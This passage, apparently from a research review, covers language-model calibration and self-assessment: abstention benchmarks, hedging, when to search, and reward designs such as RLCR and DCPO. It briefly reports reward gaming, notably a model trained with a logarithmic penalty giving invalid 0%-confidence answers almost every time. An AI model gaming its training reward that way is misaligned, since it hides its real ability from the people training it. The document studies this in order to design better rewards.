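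The Omniscience benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The table converts 2026 results on the same version of the benchmark into approximate counts per 1,000 questions. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the net score for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a list that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026. The others come from its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

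| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 570 | 370 | 60 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 550 | 220 | 230 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 190 | 180 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra gave about 180 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5 but 60 more right ones. Even if all 60 replaced wrong answers, greater knowledge would explain only a third of the drop in errors. The rest came from declining more often or giving partial answers. So the first premise describes 2025 better than 2026, although we can't tell from these figures whether the newer model is better at recognising its errors or just declines more readily.

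Gemini 4 Argon made far fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly fewer right answers. Judging its discrimination requires knowing how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all, which these scores don't show. If it would get 60% right, Argon would be losing 17% of its right answers to avoid 81% of its errors. That is better than the simulation at an AUROC of 0.85, where avoiding 80% of errors meant losing 28% of right answers. If it would get 70% right, Argon would be losing 29% of its right answers to avoid 75% of its errors, which is slightly worse than the simulation at 0.85 but still much better than at 0.71.

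In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the easiest questions in its benchmark and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, so scores on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with those in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 790 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 90 declined or partly right. Fable makes few errors mainly because it gets most questions right. On the rest, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

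Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%, so they answer at most 40 questions per 1,000 wrongly. That is already below the simulation's 5% target. But Argon's net score is no higher than 64, the third-highest on the list, so it can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question, so a low rate alone isn't evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

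### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that models should give more of their doubtful answers and say how doubtful they are. They want the wording to match the model's internal state, which they call faithful uncertainty. To measure it, a researcher samples $k$ answers to the same question and counts the number $m$ that contradict the model's claim $A$. The model's confidence in the claim is then

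$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1-\frac{m}{k}$$

The researcher then uses another language model to estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the reply's wording. This estimate is the claim's decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$. A reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between $\mathrm{dec}(A)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(A)$ over its claims. Suppose a model says that a club opened in 1961, and 8 of 20 sampled answers contradict this, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the date flatly and a reader would think the date 95% likely to be right, the reply's faithfulness is 0.65. If it writes "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" and a reader would think the date 60% likely, the reply's faithfulness is 1.

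Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 when researchers average faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. A weakness of this measure is that a model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, even though readers couldn't use its hedges to tell which answers to doubt.

Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers. Declining to give them prevents the 40% that are wrong but loses the 60% that are right. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns users that any of them might be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who doesn't know everything, but whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a guess. They also think it is easier for a model to match its stated confidence to its internal confidence than to match its answers to the world, because everything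 needed to compute its internal confidence is already in its weights.

Hedging still leaves the user with part of the problem of poor discrimination. In the simulation at an AUROC of 0.71, if the model hedges the 590 answers it would otherwise have declined, the user has to work out which of them are right (about 390) and which are wrong (about 200). That may be fine for someone who can look the answer up, but not for someone about to give a dog a dose of medicine. The other 410 answers carry no warning, and 50 of them are wrong.

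Even a perfectly faithful model can state errors confidently. If a model answers Sydney 95% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, it should sound 95% sure under this definition. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. Faithful hedges can mislead too. If a model gives the same answer in 60% of samples but such answers are right only 30% of the time, "60% sure" describes the model accurately but overstates the chance that the answer is right. Faithful uncertainty is therefore only as useful as the model's sampling confidence is accurate, and post-training often makes that confidence too high.

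The measure may also be harder to apply to reasoning models. Their answers can change with the length of the trace, so their confidence depends on whether the researcher samples answers with thinking turned on. It is also unclear whether a model can detect its own sampling confidence without generating the samples. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, and call for experiments that test whether the hedges depend on its internal state.

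Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. The paper argues that a model can hedge a single date or line of code rather than its whole reply. But it also says that users will have to learn to expect and interpret hedges.

### When to think longer or search

Yona and colleagues argue that even a model that can search the web needs to judge what it knows. It doesn't have to store every fact, but it still has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. If a search result conflicts with what the model remembers, for example, it needs some idea of how reliable its memory is.

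Self-assessment can be useful at a much lower AUROC for deciding when to search than for deciding when to decline. Suppose the simulated model, with an AUROC of 0.71, searches for only the 590 answers below its cut-off, and that search gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the question. It gets 360 right from memory and 531 by searching, for a total of 891. Choosing 590 questions to search at random would give about 838. Searching for everything would give 900, so the model avoids 41% of the searches and loses nine right answers. If it declined to answer those 590 questions instead, it would lose 390. Mistakes about what the model knows are much less harmful when it searches, because a needless search wastes only time and money.

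The decision does depend on calibration, unless the developer corrects for it. If the model is right with probability $p$ from memory and $q$ after searching, a right answer is worth $V$ and a search costs $C$, then searching is worthwhile when

$$(q-p)\,V > C$$

With $q=0.9$ and a search penalty equal to a tenth of the value of a right answer, the model should search whenever $p$ is below 0.8. An overconfident model following this rule would search too rarely.

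A similar rule applies to thinking, but low confidence alone doesn't show that thinking will help. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, thinking helps most with facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. It helps much less with facts that failed the encoding tests, for which a search is usually better. Ideally, a model would distinguish a fact it can't quite recall from one it never learned, but a single confidence score doesn't do this. Even an imperfect signal can save computation, as it did on mathematics when the probe stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B once the model had probably found the answer.

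Models don't yet seem to use their self-assessments well for these decisions. In the *Nudgeability* experiments, reasoning models typically used a tool only slightly more often on problems they would have failed without it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, searching when it doesn't help, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Their benchmark has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others are ambiguous, like asking for the capital of Georgia without saying whether it's the country or the US state. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without a search tool.

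They measured cost in tokens per correct response, counting an appropriate abstention as correct. If a model generates $g$ tokens, reads $x$ tokens and makes $s$ searches on a question, then

$$\text{cost per correct response} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and doubled the cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. If searching never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the models didn't need search for about four fifths of the questions they got right with it. A model with good self-assessment could have skipped many of those searches.

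With search, the models abstained on an average of 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7% without it. Much of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Among the other eight, abstention fell by only about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and for Kimi-K2 it rose slightly. The abstention figures don't clearly support the paper's finding that reasoning models are especially prone to over-searching. Search lowered the abstention rate by 3 points for o4-mini and 2 for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, compared with 6 for GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model.

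The evidence of wasted computation is stronger. When o4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its cost per correct response almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while its overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%. When Xie and colleagues raised its search limit from 0 to 19, most of the improvement in its answers came with the first search, and accuracy stopped rising after about seven. The cost kept growing, and the model abstained less and less on unanswerable questions. Searching a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia made the cost per correct response about 3.6 times as high, though accuracy and abstention hardly changed.

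Search results also affect whether a model abstains. When all the relevant documents a model found seemed to support an answer, it abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. When they all indicated that the question had no answer, it abstained on 89% to 99%. Some of this difference may arise because searches on questions with obvious flaws are more likely to turn up documents that point them out. Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, since people seldom write about what nobody knows. A model that relies on search to discover that a question is unanswerable will therefore often keep searching.

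The team also had models assess whether a question was answerable before answering it. Across six models, this raised abstention from 50.2% to 61.5%, lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%, and cut the cost per correct response by 9%. Putting a few examples of good abstentions in the prompt worked slightly better and cut the cost by 20%. Both methods mainly help models recognise flawed questions, and they don't test whether a model can tell that it already knows an ordinary fact before searching for it.

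## Can training make self-assessment more reliable?

The usual reward in reasoning training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that this is true whatever the model believes about the answer. They also found the same kind of scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and HLE.

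Benchmarks matter here because developers use them to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, for example, a developer who looked only at accuracy would pick OpenAI's o4-mini, which scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer.

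### Making wrong answers cost something

The 2025 paper proposes a penalty for errors that depends on a threshold $t$, and proposes telling the model what the threshold is. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying the expected score by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so answering has a positive expected score only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a threshold of 90%, a model that is 80% sure would score an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. TruthRL's reward and the Omniscience benchmark's net score both correspond to a threshold of 50%.

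A single model can do well under every threshold if the question states the threshold, because the model can adjust how often it answers. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less often will do best under one threshold and a model that answers more often will do best under another. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, tests whether current models make this adjustment. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The other two models improved less.

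The models were still much too willing to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. When the team had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Agreement between answers was therefore a sign of reliability that GPT-5 didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer.

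### Rewarding an accurate probability

A threshold only teaches a model whether its chance of success is above or below a certain value. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted a model to state the probability itself. Their method, called RLCR, has the model reason, answer, write a short analysis of what could be wrong, and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is the usual point for correctness minus the Brier penalty:

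$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it has two candidate answers, with chances of 60% and 30%. The first earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and the second earns 0.09 if the model states 30%. Stating 95% for the first answer would reduce its average reward to about 0.24.

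A model rewarded only for its Brier score could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is surely wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the reward also includes a point for correctness, that trick earns nothing, and any attempt with some chance of success and honestly stated confidence earns more on average.

A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. It is also a proper scoring rule, and it charges $-\ln q$ when the answer is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. The best confidence to state is again $p$, but the expected reward becomes

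$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an answer certain to be wrong, given at 0% confidence, earns more than an honest attempt whenever the attempt's chance of success $p$ is below about 65%. Raising the reward for a right answer from one point to $\lambda$ points lowers this threshold but can't eliminate it. The slope of the expected reward is $\lambda + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative for small enough $p$ however large $\lambda$ is. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a single point for correctness is enough to outweigh it.

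Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with the Brier penalty, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. After training with the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never predicted correctly. However, the prompt had suggested the invalid answer, and the model didn't resort to invalid answers on ordinary questions. On a set of factual questions, the logarithmic version was only about 3 points less accurate than the Brier version.

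### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question comes with several paragraphs and the answer depends on two of them. They deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other tasks, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

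| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, but mainly because the model got more answers right. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose. The model almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, which was no help in telling whether a particular answer was right. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination, on new tasks as well as on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its calibration error on the new tasks was still large, with an ECE of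 0.21.

The comparison with ordinary training somewhat overstates RLCR's advantage, because the ordinary model was never trained to state its confidence. The team got a confidence score from it by appending an unfinished sentence about confidence to its output for it to complete. The classifier is a fairer comparison. It is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict from the question and the written solution whether the ordinary model's answer is right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but did clearly worse on the other tasks.

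Training with the reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Results were weaker when the team trained the model on mathematics. On mathematics problems, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67, up from 0.47 with ordinary training, but the separate classifier reached 0.78. On five other tasks, RLCR reached only 0.60. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on the other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy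 back to 49.8%.

RLCR also helped two other models trained on HotpotQA. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC on new tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.62 after ordinary training, and calibration error was 0.17 instead of 0.29. The results for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct were similar.

Another test measured whether a model's confidence in different answers to the same question totals more than 100%. If a question has only one right answer, a model that gives 70% to "Oxford" in one attempt shouldn't give 60% to "Cambridge" in another. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's total was usually close to 100%. On unfamiliar tasks, it was often higher, so the model was still confident in answers that contradicted each other.

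### Learning from failed attempts

It is also possible to teach self-assessment by changing the training examples instead of the reward. In a common method called STaR, a model attempts each problem several times, and developers fine-tune it on the solutions that turned out right. The model never sees its failures. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, kept the failed attempts and used them for a second exercise. The model sees one of its own solutions, right or wrong, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and learns to reply "yes" or "no". Its confidence is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two:

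$$q = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This resembles P(True), so it is a reading of token probabilities and not a number that the model writes. Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds of training on the MATH benchmark. The table gives results for STaR, followed by those for EpiCaR:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.2% → 42.3% | 0.124 → 0.297 | 0.430 → 0.637 |
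| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% → 43.5% | 0.273 → 0.137 | 0.765 → 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5% → 49.8% | 0.179 → 0.131 | 0.710 → 0.797 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 7.4% → 8.6% | 0.382 → 0.108 | 0.562 → 0.568 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 13.5% → 14.4% | 0.494 → 0.415 | 0.570 → 0.595 |

Training improved both calibration and discrimination in the two larger Qwen models. The smaller Llama model became much better calibrated but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It solved fewer than one problem in ten, so lowering its confidence on every problem was enough to remove most of the calibration error. Qwen3-1.7B got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising by 0.2, but its calibration error more than doubled. A simple rescaling then reduced that error to 0.079.

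Some of these gains only repair damage from STaR. Before any training, Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.093, lower than after training with either method. The evidence of transfer is also limited. The reported benefits extend to GSM8K and to short Python programs, but GSM8K's problems are easier than the training problems and closely related to them. Confidence is still useful for combining answers. With each answer weighted by its confidence, the stronger models were as accurate over 10 attempts at a problem as STaR models were with a majority vote over 30.

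### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Damani's proof concerns the best possible outcome of training, which training might never reach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two parts of the reward conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident on average but tends to be more confident when it is right. A small change to its weights that makes right answers more common will then tend to raise its average confidence, but better calibration requires that average to fall. A change that lowers its confidence will tend to make right answers less common. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the direction of weight change that most improves accuracy is partly opposed to the direction that most improves calibration.

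This doesn't stop a model from improving at both. It can keep its reasoning and answer as they are and change only the number it writes afterwards. The team's method, DCPO, forces it to learn in this way. Correctness is the only thing that affects the reward for the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence tokens have a reward of their own. The model makes several attempts at each problem. If $\bar{c}$ is the share that are right and $c_i$ is 1 or 0 for attempt $i$, the target for the confidence $q_i$ and the reward are

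$$T_i = \lambda\,\bar{c} + (1-\lambda)\,c_i, \qquad R_i = -\,|q_i - T_i|$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 6 right attempts out of 8, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. Using the group's success rate makes the signal less noisy than a single right or wrong result.

The absolute difference is an odd choice because the paper's proof that the method leads to accurate confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, and the absolute difference isn't one. In this example, a model that can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones should give a confidence of 75%. But it would minimize the average absolute difference by always giving the more common target, 87.5%. With a squared difference, the best answer would be 75%.

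In the team's tests, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 60.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning, 56.5% after RLCR and 60.8% after DCPO. Calibration error was similar for RLCR (0.139) and DCPO (0.128), compared with 0.372 for the ordinary model's stated confidence. When the team kept DCPO's targets but applied both rewards to the whole response, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled. On three sets of programming tasks, DCPO was as accurate as ordinary training and had an average calibration error of 0.175, compared with 0.287 for ordinary training.

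In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce the loss of accuracy. They also trained Qwen3-8B with all three methods, and its accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 64.2% with ordinary training, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. DCPO was slightly better calibrated than RLCR but had a lower AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.82). Damani's team also found almost no loss of accuracy, so the conflict between accuracy and calibration seems to depend on the details of training. It may arise when a model hasn't yet learned to state low confidence. If the model always states 90%, RLCR gives it a negative average reward on questions where its chance of success is below 45%, so it could get a higher reward by giving up and stating 0%.

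### Confidence levels that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually writes. Wang and colleagues found that before training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. If the model states confidence level $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and this level earns an average reward of $u_i$ while the average over all levels is $J$, then the push that training gives to level $i$ is

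$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 30% of the time. It states 90% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 30% once. Stating 30% is much better, with an average Brier penalty of 0.21 rather than 0.57. But because the model rarely states 30%, training's push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.004. If the model already stated 30% half the time, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong.

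The team's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training problem 50 times, and a program replaces the confidence in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, right attempts get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, so the average confidence over all 50 equals the success rate of 0.6. The program then selects examples so that every confidence level appears equally often. The model learns to imitate the confidence in all the selected responses, but the reasoning only in the right ones.

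The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics. The unfamiliar tasks are mostly factual questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
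| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

CalibSFT also helped three other reinforcement-learning methods without reducing average accuracy. For Gemma4-E2B, using CalibSFT before RLCR, rather than RLCR alone, lowered average calibration error from 0.23 to 0.12 and raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74. The paper's explanation for why plain RLCR falls short is less well supported. Its training curves show calibration error falling while AUROC stays flat, but in the final mathematics tests RLCR had a much higher AUROC than the untrained model.

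Calibration carried over to unfamiliar tasks much better than discrimination did. With both steps, calibration error on those tasks fell by more than half, while AUROC rose only from 0.66 to between 0.71 and 0.73. Fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC to 0.61. Training on mathematics seems to teach a model to be less sure in general, which is useful, but little about which of its factual answers are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model in the previous section had to give up half its right answers to cut its errors to 5%. RLCR improved discrimination more in Damani's experiment, with an AUROC of 0.68 on new tasks compared with 0.50 after ordinary training. That training set used factual questions with missing evidence, which may teach more transferable signs of doubt than mathematics does.

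### New self-knowledge or better reporting?

Training could improve stated confidence by giving a model new information about its own reliability, or by getting it to report information it already had. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward for an answer with stated confidence $q$ is $2q - q^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. This is the same as RLCR's reward, since $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$. On factual questions, training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

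The trained model's Brier score of 0.166 is too low to be explained by lower confidence alone. A model that was right 35.8% of the time and always stated 35.8% confidence would score 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23. The trained model must therefore have stated higher confidence, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues then looked at the activations where the model writes its confidence, and worked out which digit each layer favoured. Before training, high digits dominated at the last layer for right and wrong answers alike. After training, the late layers shifted towards low digits when the answer was wrong. Most of the model's other activations hardly changed. This fits the idea that training improved how the model turns an existing signal into a written number. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a small new signal could also leave most activations unchanged.

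Simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. In Damani's experiment on HotpotQA, the ordinary model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.50), but its answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72. After RLCR, stated confidence reached 0.69. The ordinary model's probabilities therefore already held as much information about its answers as stated confidence did after RLCR. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-8B's probabilities for its whole responses had an average AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics, while stated confidence after RLCR reached 0.75.

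Token probabilities can't account for all the improvement. They scored 0.60 on Damani's new tasks, compared with 0.68 for RLCR, and 0.52 on mathematics, compared with 0.67. Some of the difference could come from other signals in the activations, since Zhang's team found that probes could judge intermediate answers well in reasoning models without this training. The rest could be knowledge the model gained from its graded answers rather than from introspection.

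A separate model can also learn from the same record. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only questions and written solutions, and it nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA and beat it on mathematics. RLCR did better on new tasks. They suggest that a model that both solves and judges a problem can use its own internal representations, or that reinforcement learning may teach skills that generalise better, but they didn't test these explanations against each other. They found that RLCR's written analyses helped small classifiers judge its answers but made no difference to classifiers with 7 billion parameters, which could apparently find the same information in the solution.

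Guo's team also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. This task is less like reporting an existing number, and training on it changed the model's later layers much more than the confidence training did. The reward was 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

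Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of the gain may come from learning the format, because the model completed its final answer line in only 59% of responses before training and in nearly all of them afterwards. When a probe used the marked steps to decide when to search for more information, it flagged 88% of the wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The 83% is less impressive if about 71% of all answers were wrong, as they were on the six sets, because flagging answers at random would then be right 71% of the time.
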